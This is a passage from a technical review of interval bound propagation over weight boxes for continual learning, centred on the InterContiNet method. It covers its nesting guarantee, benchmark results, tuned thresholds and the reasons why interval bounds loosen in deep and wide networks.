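Continual learning needs the bound to hold after the training data for a task have gone. Wołczyk and colleagues achieve this by nesting, which means that the box for each new task stays inside the box for the task before. Let Θₖ be the box at the end of task k and Θⱼ the box after some later task j. Since Θⱼ lies inside Θₖ, every network in the later box was already in the earlier one. This gives

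highest loss on task k in Θⱼ ≤ highest loss on task k in Θₖ ≤ worst-case cross-entropy on task k, computed over Θₖ.

The user can calculate the last quantity when task k ends and store it. It remains a valid bound without further access to the data. The same argument applies to certified accuracy, with the inequalities reversed.

Theorem 3.2, as printed, reverses the first of these inequalities. It states that the highest loss on the old task over the later box is at least the highest over the earlier box, and gives the nesting of the boxes as the reason. Nesting implies the opposite, because removing networks from a box cannot increase the maximum loss. The mistake does not affect the method, and the paper uses the correct direction elsewhere, including in its guarantee that accuracy on a task will never fall below the certified accuracy computed for that task's own box.

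The running example confirms the correction. The table gives the bounds for boxes with the same centre and different radii, so each box lies inside the next.

| Radius of every weight | Lead guaranteed by IBP | True smallest lead | Worst-case cross-entropy from IBP | True highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 | 1.095 | 1.178 | 0.289 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.885 | 0.402 | 0.346 |
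| 0.2 | −0.030 | 0.390 | 0.708 | 0.517 |

If the first task ends with a radius of 0.1 and the second shrinks it to 0.05, the highest loss on this example falls from 0.346 to 0.269. Under the printed theorem, it could only stay the same or rise. The last row shows a false alarm, in which every network in the box classifies correctly by a margin of at least 0.39 but the separate logit bounds do not prove this.

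The guarantee limits forgetting but does not rule it out. As Wołczyk and colleagues put it, the worst solution in the box will not get even worse. A network at the centre of the box with radius 0.1 has a loss of 0.201, and later training could move it to a corner where the loss is 0.346, which is still within the stored limit of 0.402.

### What training on the bound changes

The bound of 0.402 has three parts. About 0.20 is the loss at the centre, 0.14 comes from real differences between the networks in the box, and 0.06 is looseness in the intervals. Training can lower the total by reducing any of them.

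The first part falls as the centre becomes a better classifier, as in ordinary training. The second falls as the radii shrink, and some radii affect it much more than others. The most sensitive weight in the first layer connects the first input to the first hidden unit. Halving its radius from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the guaranteed lead from 0.705 to 0.795. Halving the radius of the weight from that hidden unit to the first logit raises the lead only to 0.7225. Training on the bound therefore tends to narrow the sensitive intervals first and leave the others wider.

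If nothing stops it, minimising the bound shrinks the box too far, because the easiest way to remove all uncertainty is to reduce every radius to zero. That leaves one network and no room to learn anything new. Any method that minimises the bound therefore needs a rule that limits the shrinking, such as a minimum box size or a stopping point.

Training can reduce the looseness by finding weights that suit interval arithmetic. Suppose the last layer's rows change from (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.4) and (−1, −0.1), with the same radii. Both logits lose 0.6 times the second hidden signal, so their difference is unchanged and the central network gives every input the same class probabilities. The true worst loss is still 0.346. But a high second signal can no longer raise the second logit, because the logit's weight on that signal now lies in [−0.2, 0]. The separate bounds become 0.57 for the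 first logit and −0.315 for the second, which gives the exact lead of 0.885. The bound on the worst-case cross-entropy therefore falls from 0.402 to the true value of 0.346.

That improvement has no downside, but tightening bounds usually does. Mao and colleagues studied this trade-off for input boxes and fixed weights. They define tightness as the true radius of an output divided by the radius that IBP computes, so a value of 1 means that the bounds are exact. In a two-layer linear network, tightness is 1 only if, for every input and output, all paths between them have the same sign and so cannot cancel. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can then be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100.

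Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on a linear network, the additional gradient from the IBP loss increases tightness. They measured the effect in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared it with adversarial training, which uses attacks to find bad inputs and does not compute interval bounds.

| Input radius | Training | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered images |
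|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% |

IBP training made the bounds more than a hundred times tighter in both cases, but reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points at the smaller radius and 27 at the larger. These figures do not apply directly to weight boxes, because multiplying uncertain weights and signals loosens the bounds further. The same mechanism still works for weight boxes, but only if the centres of the intervals are trained on the bound. InterContiNet, the training algorithm in the 2022 paper, trains the centres on ordinary cross-entropy and only the radii on the bound, so it does little to move the centres towards weights with tight bounds.

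### Other data and other changes

The theorem holds for any labelled example, but the guarantee covers only the examples used to compute it. Wołczyk and colleagues use the training set, and acknowledge that the network's outputs on test data may change in ways the guarantee does not cover. A certified accuracy of 90% on the training images does not prove that a network in the box will classify 90% of new images correctly.

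*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* also runs the calculation on a test image, to bound how much the losses of two networks in a box can differ. In the running example, the best case the intervals allow is a first logit of 1.98 and a second of −0.375, for a loss of 0.091. The losses of any two networks in the box therefore differ by at most 0.402 − 0.091 = 0.311 on this input. Certified accuracy on a held-out set would give a guarantee for those images. A claim about all future images also needs a statistical correction for the limited sample, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues later added.

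The guarantee also holds only while every weight stays inside its interval, although a network outside the box may still work well. It does not cover changes to the network's structure either. For example, a new output class adds a logit that the original calculation did not include, and that logit could exceed the correct one even if every old weight stays inside its interval.

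## 2022: InterContiNet trains each task inside the last task's box

InterContiNet (Interval Continual Learning) is the algorithm Wołczyk and colleagues built around the worst-case loss. For each new task, they formally aim to find the box with the lowest worst-case loss among those that lie inside the previous box and exceed a minimum size. The algorithm starts from a box that is too large and shrinks it until enough examples pass the certification test, rather than enforcing the minimum size directly.

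### Two phases for each task

For each task, training goes through four steps. The first trains the centres and the other three set the radii.

1. Keep the radii fixed and train the centres on ordinary cross-entropy. From the second task on, each centre can move only within its weight's previous interval.
2. Freeze the centres and set every radius to the largest value that still fits inside the previous interval. The first task has no previous interval, so the experimenter chooses a starting radius.
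3. Reduce the radii by gradient descent on the worst-case cross-entropy.
4. Stop when certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy on the training data.

That fraction is the accuracy threshold. If a network classifies 98% of the training examples correctly and the threshold is 0.9, the shrinking stops once at least 88.2% of all training examples are certified. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee and leaves a smaller box for later tasks.

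The guarantee is relative to the accuracy the network reached on the task, so a high threshold can still guarantee a low accuracy. If the network learns a task to only 50% accuracy, a threshold of 0.8 guarantees 40%.

The stopping rule is also less strict than a proof requires. To save time, Wołczyk and colleagues estimate both accuracies with running averages over the last few batches. Their pseudocode also stops after a maximum number of passes through the data and returns the current box, even if it has missed the target. One more pass over the whole training set with the final box would give an exact certified accuracy, but they do not describe such a pass.

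### Keeping the new interval inside the old one

Training does not adjust the centres and radii directly from the second task on. Each weight has two unrestricted numbers, μ and ν, which determine its new interval:

new centre = old centre + tanh(μ) × old radius

new radius = σ(ν) × the smaller of (old upper end − new centre) and (new centre − old lower end)

The tanh function gives a value between −1 and 1, so the new centre cannot leave the old interval. The sigmoid function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so the new radius cannot exceed the distance from that centre to the nearer end of the old interval. The new interval therefore lies inside the old one, whatever values training gives to μ and ν.

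Suppose a weight's old interval is [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1, and the new task moves the centre to 1.6, which corresponds to tanh(μ) = 0.6. The distances to the two ends are 0.4 and 1.6, so the largest radius that fits is 0.4. If the shrinking step halves that radius, the new interval is [1.4, 1.8]. Halving the old radius of 1 instead would give [1.1, 2.1], which extends beyond the old interval and would break the guarantee.

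This construction excludes more values than safety requires. Every value between 0 and 2 was safe for the old task, but once the centre is at 1.6, the new interval can be at most [1.2, 2]. Values below 1.2 are excluded before the shrinking starts, only because the interval must be symmetric around its centre. If a third task then moves the centre to 1.5 and again keeps half of the largest radius, the interval becomes [1.45, 1.55], a twentieth of its original length.

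Small intervals also slow down learning, even for weights that are nowhere near an edge. At the start of a task, when the weight is at the middle of its old interval, the gradient for μ is the ordinary gradient for the weight multiplied by the old radius. The resulting change in μ is multiplied by the radius again when it moves the weight. A step therefore moves the weight by

learning rate × gradient × (old radius)².

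With a radius of 0.1, the step is a hundredth of what the same learning rate would produce in ordinary training. Changing the weights slowly also slows forgetting, even without a guarantee, which matters when interpreting the experiments.

### Memory and computing time

InterContiNet stores two extra numbers per weight, the weight's previous centre and radius. Online elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs the same amount of extra storage. EWC is a regularisation method that penalises changes to a weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. The online version keeps one running estimate instead of one per task.

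Training the centres takes about as much compute as ordinary training. Only the radius phase propagates intervals, which takes about three times as much compute per pass. Wołczyk and colleagues describe this phase as a small part of the total training.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues later timed several methods on two tasks of Split MNIST with a small convolutional network. InterContiNet took 70 seconds on average, including 52 to compute the box, while ordinary training took 16 seconds. These times depend on the settings chosen for the comparison, but they show that the radius phase can take up most of the training time.

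### Observed accuracy

The MNIST experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, or roughly 480,000 weights for 28 × 28 pixel images. The experiments on Split FashionMNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing instead of digits, used the same network. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wołczyk and colleagues adapted AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to small images. They chose it because it has no batch normalisation, a common component that their guarantee cannot accommodate. They do not report how many weights their version has, but the original AlexNet had about 60 million.

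In the task-incremental setting, each task has its own output layer. The weights of these layers are single numbers rather than intervals, so the box covers only the layers that the tasks share. In the domain- and class-incremental settings, all tasks use the same output layer, so the box covers the whole network.

The paper mainly compared InterContiNet with regularisation methods. It left out replay methods and methods that give each task its own part of the network. Among the regularisation methods, memory aware synapses (MAS) penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises differences between the network's outputs on the new task's data and those the old network gave on the same data.

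The table shows test accuracy averaged over all five tasks after training on the last one, as a mean of five runs. The last row gives the result of training on all the data together.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, domain | CIFAR-10, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.27% | 64.58% | 19.01% | 64.74% | 69.22% | 15.56% |
| EWC | 97.01% | 76.90% | 18.90% | 67.33% | 70.26% | 11.83% |
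| MAS | 96.52% | 84.41% | 17.38% | 66.20% | 72.54% | 11.79% |
| LwF | 97.03% | 82.76% | 49.37% | 93.03% | 76.97% | 13.89% |
| InterContiNet | 98.93% | 77.77% | 40.73% | 72.64% | 69.48% | 19.07% |
| All data together | 99.74% | 99.03% | 98.49% | 93.11% | 90.54% | 82.72% |

All of these figures are observed accuracies of the network at the centre of the final box. None of them is a guarantee.

InterContiNet has the highest score of any sequential method in the MNIST task setting, but the margin is small and the baselines may be weak. The baselines were trained with a learning rate of 0.001, while InterContiNet used a tuned rate of 1 for its centres. Wołczyk and colleagues measured 96.19% for synaptic intelligence, another method based on the importance of weights, but Krukowski and colleagues list 99.09% for it on the same benchmark, in a table of results taken from other papers. On FashionMNIST,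 InterContiNet reached 98.37% in the task setting, slightly more than the 97.98% from training on all the data together, so this test can barely distinguish between good methods.

In the domain setting, InterContiNet was about level with EWC on MNIST and well behind MAS. On FashionMNIST it reached 92.65%, the same score as a simple penalty that treats changes to all weights equally. Its 69.48% on CIFAR-10 was no better than training without protection, given a standard deviation of 1.36 points.

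In the class setting on MNIST, InterContiNet scored more than twice as high as EWC and MAS, but lower than LwF. The ranking was the same on FashionMNIST, where InterContiNet scored 35.11% and LwF 39.51%. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that both methods benefit from knowing the final number of classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, InterContiNet's 19.07% is the best score in its column, but a network that has learned only the last task could reach 20%.

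The gap to LwF is widest in the CIFAR-10 task setting, where LwF came within 0.1 points of training on all the data together and InterContiNet was 20 points lower. InterContiNet varied less between runs than the other weight-based methods, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points compared with their 7 to 9. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that constraining the network's outputs works better for this problem than constraining its weights. Many different weight settings produce nearly the same outputs, and a box around one of them excludes most of the others.

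On the 20-task version of Split CIFAR-100 in the task setting, InterContiNet performed about as well as the other weight-based methods and could still learn new tasks at the end, but LwF was again far ahead. Krukowski and colleagues give InterContiNet's average accuracy in this run as 42.0%, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Guaranteed accuracy

The guarantees depend on the thresholds, which Wołczyk and colleagues tuned separately for each benchmark and list in an appendix. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the stopping rule's accuracy floor is at most the threshold. The table compares this maximum with the accuracy of guessing.

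| Benchmark and setting | Threshold | Highest floor demanded | Guessing | Learning rate for radii | Starting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task | 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| MNIST, domain | 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 1000 | 1 |
| MNIST, class | 0.8 | 80% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, task | 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, domain | 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, class | 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
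| CIFAR-10, task | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, task | 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 100 | 0.5 |

The thresholds are high enough to give useful guarantees on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but they are at or below chance on both CIFAR benchmarks. On a two-class task, a 10% threshold rules out only networks that are wrong more than 90% of the time, so the guarantee is vacuous, although observed accuracy in the same run was 72.64%. Certified accuracy could have ended up above the threshold if the last shrinking step overshot the target, but Wołczyk and colleagues report no certified accuracies for these runs.

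The MNIST guarantee also helps to explain the low class-incremental score. With a threshold of 0.8, each task should keep at least 80% of the accuracy it had when the network learned it. The final average was 40.73%, so the average at the time of learning was at most about 51%, assuming that the stopping rule reached its target and that training and test accuracy were similar. If the network learned the first pair of digits almost perfectly, it learned the other four pairs to an average of at most 39%. The main problem was therefore that the first boxes left too little room to learn the later digits, rather than that the network forgot earlier ones.

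### Learning rates from 1000 down to 10⁻²⁰

The learning rates for the radii cover 23 orders of magnitude. Wołczyk and colleagues explain that the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss differ by orders of magnitude, so the centres and the radii need separate rates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the range to numerical instability. They think interval bounds become so loose on medium-sized networks that the method needs extremely small rates.

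The large learning rates are instead due to the sigmoid's small slope. After each task, ν returns to 5, where the slope is only 0.0066. This slope scales both the gradient for ν and how much a change in ν changes the radius. If the largest radius that fits is 1, a rate of 1000 for ν has the same effect as a rate of about 0.04 applied directly to the radius.

The tiny learning rates are harder to explain. PyTorch, the framework used in the experiments, normally stores numbers with 32 bits, so rounding erases any change to the number 5 smaller than about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At a learning rate of 10⁻²⁰, the gradient for ν must exceed 2 × 10¹³ to have any effect. Either the gradients were that large, which would mean that the bounds on the logits were extremely loose, or the radii never moved.

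Network size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same AlexNet used a rate of 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 task setting and 100 on CIFAR-100. The task setting may be able to tolerate a collapse of the box. If one huge step shrank every interval in the shared layers to almost nothing, those layers would freeze, but each new task could still train its own output layer on the frozen features. In the other two settings, a collapse would stop all learning. This is a conjecture, since the paper gives no radii for the CIFAR runs. The paper's public code repository, gmum's *IntervalNet*, includes scripts for the experiments, so others could test this.

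### How the threshold trades stability for plasticity

To study the trade-off, Wołczyk and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST in the domain setting with several thresholds. The network had 95.3% accuracy at the end of the first task, so with a threshold of 95%, its accuracy on that task cannot fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, whatever the later tasks are. Higher thresholds reduced forgetting and lowered accuracy on new tasks, as intended.

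At the other extreme, a threshold of 0.05 guaranteed only about 4.8% accuracy on the first task, yet actual accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this was not guaranteed and might not have lasted through further training. The certificate accounted for very little of the retention in this run. The later tasks may not have pushed the weights towards the corners of the box where first-task accuracy is low, and the small steps that the tanh formula produces may have helped.

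They also tracked the sum of all the radii rather than the volume of the box, which falls to zero as soon as a single weight becomes fixed. The sum fell fastest with high thresholds, mostly during the radius phase, but even the strictest threshold left some room for learning. However, the sum is a crude measure of plasticity. Because the sensitive intervals tend to shrink first, a large sum may come mainly from weights that hardly affect the output and are of little use for a new task.

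### The claim of polynomial time

Wołczyk and colleagues claim that their approach "reduces the NP-hard [continual learning] problem back to polynomial time". Parts of the calculation clearly take polynomial time, including intersecting boxes and bounding the loss over them. InterContiNet doesn't need to intersect boxes, because its formulas put each new box inside the old one.

For the problem as a whole, the support comes from Theorem B.5 in the appendix. It considers networks with a single numerical output and assumes that each training example has a box in which every network's output is within ε of the target. It concludes that the intersection of these boxes lies inside the set of acceptable weights for the task. This is true, but it falls short of the claim in three ways:

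- The theorem assumes that the boxes exist and gives no method for finding them.
- The intersection may be empty. An empty set lies inside every other set, so the theorem would still hold, but there would be no network to use.
- The definition of acceptable weights includes the condition that they lie inside the boxes. In the setting of Knoblauch and colleagues, any weights that perform well enough are acceptable.

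The two-weight model from earlier shows the difference between checking whether two particular boxes intersect, which is fast, and finding out whether any weights suit both tasks, which is hard. For the first task, w₁ + w₂ must lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and for the second, w₁ − w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The box with centre (1, 1) and radius 0.2 is safe for the first task, and the box with centre (1.5, 0.5) and the same radius is safe for the second. These boxes do not intersect, because w₁ is at most 1.2 in the first and at least 1.3 in the second, yet the weights (1.5, 0.5) solve both tasks exactly.

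Training also does not ensure that InterContiNet finds good boxes. It runs gradient descent for a limited number of passes, which takes polynomial time but may fail to find good centres or may leave a box that contains no solution to the next task. Ordinary training without protection runs in polynomial time in the same sense. Knoblauch and colleagues describe existing continual learning algorithms as polynomial-time heuristics for an NP-hard problem, with no performance guarantees. InterContiNet is also a heuristic, but it adds a guarantee for old tasks. It has no guarantee for new tasks, while an optimal learner, as they define it, must succeed on both.

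Wołczyk and colleagues are more careful in the slides for their conference talk. They present their work as a simpler setting with additional assumptions, and claim polynomial time only for finding intersections between boxes. They also note in the paper that convex polytopes would have been enough to make intersections tractable. They use boxes because interval arithmetic can bound a network's loss over them.

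### Limitations the authors acknowledge

Wołczyk and colleagues list several limitations besides batch normalisation, the reliance on training data and the forgetting that the guarantee still allows. They tested the method only on classification, although they expect that simple changes to the loss would extend it to other problems, such as predicting a number.

The InterContiNet paper also warns that a malicious dataset could cause arbitrarily large forgetting or a complete loss of the ability to learn. Later data cannot push accuracy below a properly certified floor, so severe forgetting is possible only where the floor is low, as it was on CIFAR. The network could lose its ability to learn even with a high floor, because a strict certificate can leave almost no room in the box and no later task can enlarge it.

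Their last concern is that the box could shrink to zero volume over a very long sequence of tasks or in a very deep network. They found no collapse in the FashionMNIST study, and they take the continued learning over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks as further evidence against a rapid one. The CIFAR-100 evidence is weak because that run used a threshold of 0.05, which guessing could meet, and gave each task an output layer with no intervals. The deepest network trained with a threshold above the level of guessing had two hidden layers.

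## Why the bounds loosen as networks grow deeper and wider

The weak results on larger networks are often explained by saying that interval bounds "do not scale", which covers four separate problems. Intervals grow as they pass through the layers. Boxes for different tasks may not intersect. Some small changes to the weights actually ruin a network, however precisely one measures their effect. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, breaks the guarantee at any network size. Tighter bounds would directly help only with the growth of the intervals.

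### The wrapping effect

Suppose two signals lie in a square with radius 1, and a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The result is a diamond of the same size. Interval arithmetic can store only upright boxes, so it encloses the diamond in a larger square with radius 1.41. The next layer rotates that larger square, so the box has to grow again by the same factor. After eight layers the rotations add up to 360 degrees and the true signals are back in the original square, but the computed box has a radius of 16.

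Intervals grow over successive steps because each step encloses its result in a new box, which is called the wrapping effect. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025), which presents a continual learning method that puts intervals around a network's signals instead of its weights, attributes the excessive looseness of interval bounds in deep networks to this effect. The method therefore uses interval arithmetic only within single layers.

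The growth follows from the centre-radius rule. For fixed weights the new radius is |W|r, so if all the incoming signals have the same radius, each output's radius is that value times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. For the rotation that sum is 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.41. A wide layer has far more entries per row, so the sum can be much larger.

### How fast the radii grow

The standard initialisation for ReLU networks draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of signals entering the unit. This keeps ordinary signals at about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is 2/√(πn), so the absolute weights in a row add up to about 1.13√n. This sum is about 23 for a width of 400, as in InterContiNet's MNIST network, and 72 for a width of 4,096, as in the fully connected layers of the original AlexNet. Three layers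 of the larger width can multiply an interval's radius by about 377,000.

The ReLU reduces this growth by removing the negative part of every interval. If the centres are as likely to be negative as positive, it halves the intervals on average. The factor per layer is then 0.56√n, which is 11 at width 400 and 36 at width 4,096. Together, the three layers of width 4,096 multiply a radius by about 47,000.

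Random changes affect the outputs much less than worst-case changes do, because their positive and negative effects mostly cancel. The table compares the two for layers of width 400, where every weight in one layer may change by up to 0.0001 (about 0.14% of a typical weight) and the other layers are fixed. It shows the average effect on one output, which is typically about 1.4 in size. These figures are rough estimates for an untrained network, calculated from the initialisation formula, not published measurements.

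| Fixed layers after the changed one | Random changes | True worst case | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 32 |

When at most one fixed layer follows the changed layer, the interval bound on a single output is exact, because each unit in the changed layer has its own weights and all these units can reach their worst values at once. From the second fixed layer on, the effects of different paths partly cancel, and the true worst case stops growing (assuming few ReLU units switch on or off). Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation and multiplies the radius by 11 at each of these layers.

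A change designed to do harm has more than a hundred times the effect of a random one, so the difference between 0.002 and 0.25 is real, and no better bound can remove it. The rest of the gap, from 0.25 to 32, comes from looseness in the interval bound. At width 4,096, the same radius of 0.0001 gives an interval bound of 8 after one fixed layer and nearly 11,000 after three.

Worst-case training can leave the early layers almost frozen because the same radius adds more to the bound in an early layer than in a late one. At width 400, a radius in a layer followed by three fixed layers adds about 1,400 times as much as it would in the last layer. To contribute equally, the earlier layer's intervals must be about 1,400 times narrower.

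Loose bounds also limit how much a network can learn from a new task. With three fixed layers, the interval bound is about 127 times the true worst case. If training shrinks the intervals until the bound on an output's change is 1, no weights in the box can change that output by more than about 0.008. This estimate depends only on the sizes of weights and signals, so it applies to images from a new task as well as to old ones, and the changed layer can then learn almost nothing.

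### What slows the growth

The growth factor depends on how many signals each unit adds up, not on the total number of weights. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 incoming channels, each output adds up 576 signals, whatever the size of the image, which gives a factor of about 14 after the ReLU. A small network with many layers can therefore have looser bounds than a much larger one with few layers. This is consistent with the tight certificates that Wicker and colleagues obtained for a network with about 670,000 weights in only two hidden layers.

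Smaller starting weights slow the absolute growth of the radii, but they shrink the ordinary signals by the same proportion, so the radii grow just as fast relative to the signals. Training the centres on the bound helps more, because it can reduce the sums of absolute weights. But it lowers accuracy, as Mao and colleagues found for input boxes, and InterContiNet does not train its centres this way.

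Kaulen and colleagues list other remedies for training on input boxes. Special initialisation and regularisation shorten the slow increase of ε that Gowal and colleagues needed, and "ReLU shrinking" multiplies the bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation. Shrinking is less useful for weight boxes because it makes the bounds unsound. This is acceptable for input boxes because a separate, exact method can check the finished network. Weight boxes also need a sound bound for that final check, but exact checking is much harder when the weights are uncertain.

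### Fragility in trained networks

The estimates above are for random weights. Two studies measured how much change trained networks can tolerate.

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for the largest ε such that changing each weight in one layer of a ten-layer network by up to ε could not alter the predicted class of an image. They used linear bounds, which track how signals depend on the changed weights and are usually tighter than intervals. They compared the results with the fault sneaking attack, which changes the weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images but classifies the others as before.

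| Changed layer | MNIST, certified safe | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified safe | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

On MNIST, the certified radius falls by a factor of more than 4,000 over three layers, while the attack size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude that the linear bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. They also note that the attack needs smaller changes in earlier layers, so those layers really are somewhat more fragile.

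The comparison leaves a wide range of possible values for the true limit. The attack must change the classification of several chosen images without affecting the rest, which is harder than spoiling one image, so its size is a poor guide to the smallest harmful change. This is clearest in the last layer, where each logit depends linearly on its own weights and the certificate for an image is exact, so the ninefold gap cannot come from loose bounds. In layer 7 the gap is a factor of 21,000, and loose bounds probably explain much of it, but perhaps not all. Linear bounds are exact at a ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, and when the weights change by only two millionths, few intervals should contain zero. Some of the fall in the certified radius may therefore reflect real sensitivity to weight changes.

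When weights in several layers may change, their effects interact, which makes linear bounds harder to calculate. Weng and colleagues therefore combine their linear bounds with interval bound propagation, but this brings back the wrapping effect. Their certificates were still useful for rounding weights to fewer bits, a common way to make networks smaller. Keeping the rounded weights within a typical certified radius raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer network on photographs of house numbers by about ten percentage points.

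Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a simpler bound on how much one class's lead over another can change. If the weights change in only one layer, somewhere before the last, the bound is the product of ε, the sum of the absolute signals entering that layer, the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer between it and the last, and the summed absolute difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. The centre-radius rule multiplies layer by layer in the same way. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the error grows so rapidly through the layers that only small weight changes are practical.

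They also attacked networks directly, following the gradient of the loss for up to 200 steps while keeping every weight within ε of its trained value. Their MNIST network had layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, or about 111,000 weights. In one experiment they trained it on only 1,000 images, with a loss meant to make it robust. Test accuracy under attack was 67.9% when each weight could change by up to 0.001 and 55.1% when it could change by up to 0.002. A change of 0.002 is about 4% of a typical starting weight in the first layer.

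The attack found actual weights that gave wrong answers, so losses of this size are not due to loose bounds. No sound method could have certified those images over those boxes. Any one altered network may still have higher accuracy, because the attack formula uses the gradient for an individual example, and different weights may cause different errors.

Training can reduce this fragility, although tighter bounds cannot. Tsai and colleagues added their bound to the loss, along with a penalty on the largest row and column sums of absolute weights. In the experiment with 1,000 images, the best penalty raised the two accuracies to 75.1% and 61.3%. In a separate comparison, the best settings roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, compared with ordinary training. Training directly on attacked weights, the equivalent of adversarial training for images, was not effective.

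### Do boxes for different tasks overlap?

Krukowski and colleagues give another explanation for InterContiNet's limits in the HINT paper. They argue that training boxes for different tasks to intersect is difficult in a space with so many dimensions, which restricts the method to fairly simple networks and datasets.

The geometry behind this argument is correct. Two boxes intersect only if their intervals overlap for every weight. Without biases, a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs has

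784 × 400 + 400 × 400 + 400 × 10 = 477,600 weights.

Suppose two separately trained boxes overlap in each weight with probability 0.99999, independently of the others. The probability that they overlap in all of them is

0.99999^477,600 ≈ 0.008.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 produces nearly five failures on average in a network of this size, and one is enough to separate the boxes. With 60 million weights, the probability of no failures would be about 10⁻²⁶⁰. These numbers only illustrate the risk, because real intervals are not independent and tasks trained from the same starting weights may leave most weights close together.

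InterContiNet avoids this risk because it builds each new box inside the previous one. More generally, safe boxes always intersect if they all contain the network's current weights. The HINT paper's diagnosis therefore applies to boxes that are trained separately and then combined. InterContiNet's difficulty is that the remaining box, though never empty, may not contain a good solution to the next task.

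Whether a narrow box still contains a solution to the new task depends on the kind of change the task requires. If every weight has a radius of 0.0001, a single weight can move by only 0.0001, but moving all 477,600 weights by that amount takes the network √477,600, or about 691, times as far in weight space. A narrow box may therefore still contain a solution that makes tiny adjustments to very many weights, but not one that needs a large change to a few.

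Other continual learning methods can also run out of capacity. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that the penalties in EWC can accumulate until they prevent learning, and that PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, can run out of trainable weights.

Volume is a poor measure of how much room is left in a box. It is the product of all the box's widths, so narrowing each of the 477,600 intervals by 0.001% reduces the volume to 0.8% of its former value, even though the box is almost unchanged. Halving every interval divides the volume by a number with more than 143,000 digits.

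Using the logarithm of the volume solves the numerical problem but, like the sum of the radii, counts all weights as equally valuable. If a pixel at the edge of the image is black in every training digit, none of the 400 weights attached to it affects the training loss. Their intervals can be extremely wide and offset narrow intervals elsewhere in the total, without helping the network learn another digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the largest safe region may be large only in directions that do not help with later tasks.

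### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation rescales each signal inside a network by subtracting the signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the current batch of examples. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances. When the network is in use, it rescales with these stored averages, because inputs may arrive one at a time.

The running averages can break a guarantee even if no weight changes. Suppose a hidden signal has the value 3 for an image from the first task, with a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the rescaled signal is 1. If training on the second task moves the stored mean to 5, the same image gives −2, which the next ReLU turns into 0. The weight box does not limit this change because it does not cover the averages. As Wołczyk and colleagues explain, nobody can foresee how these statistics will change,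 so interval arithmetic cannot give a reliable guarantee.

Input boxes don't have this problem. Certification against altered images happens after training, when the averages are constants. Rescaling is then a multiplication and an addition, which interval arithmetic handles exactly for each signal. Kaulen and colleagues mention batch normalisation among the improvements that gave certified training better results with a shorter schedule. That benefit does not carry over to weight boxes, because they have to cover training that has not happened yet.

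Batch normalisation causes a second difficulty, during training itself. The mean and standard deviation of a batch depend on the signals, which depend on the uncertain weights, so these statistics become intervals too. In the HINT paper, Krukowski and colleagues derive interval formulas for fully connected and convolutional layers but say that similar ones are not easy to obtain for batch normalisation. From their experiments, they suspect that the lack of a simple substitute causes many of the problems in training convolutional networks with intervals. If they are right, some of the poor results on photographs are due to a missing component rather than to the number of weights.

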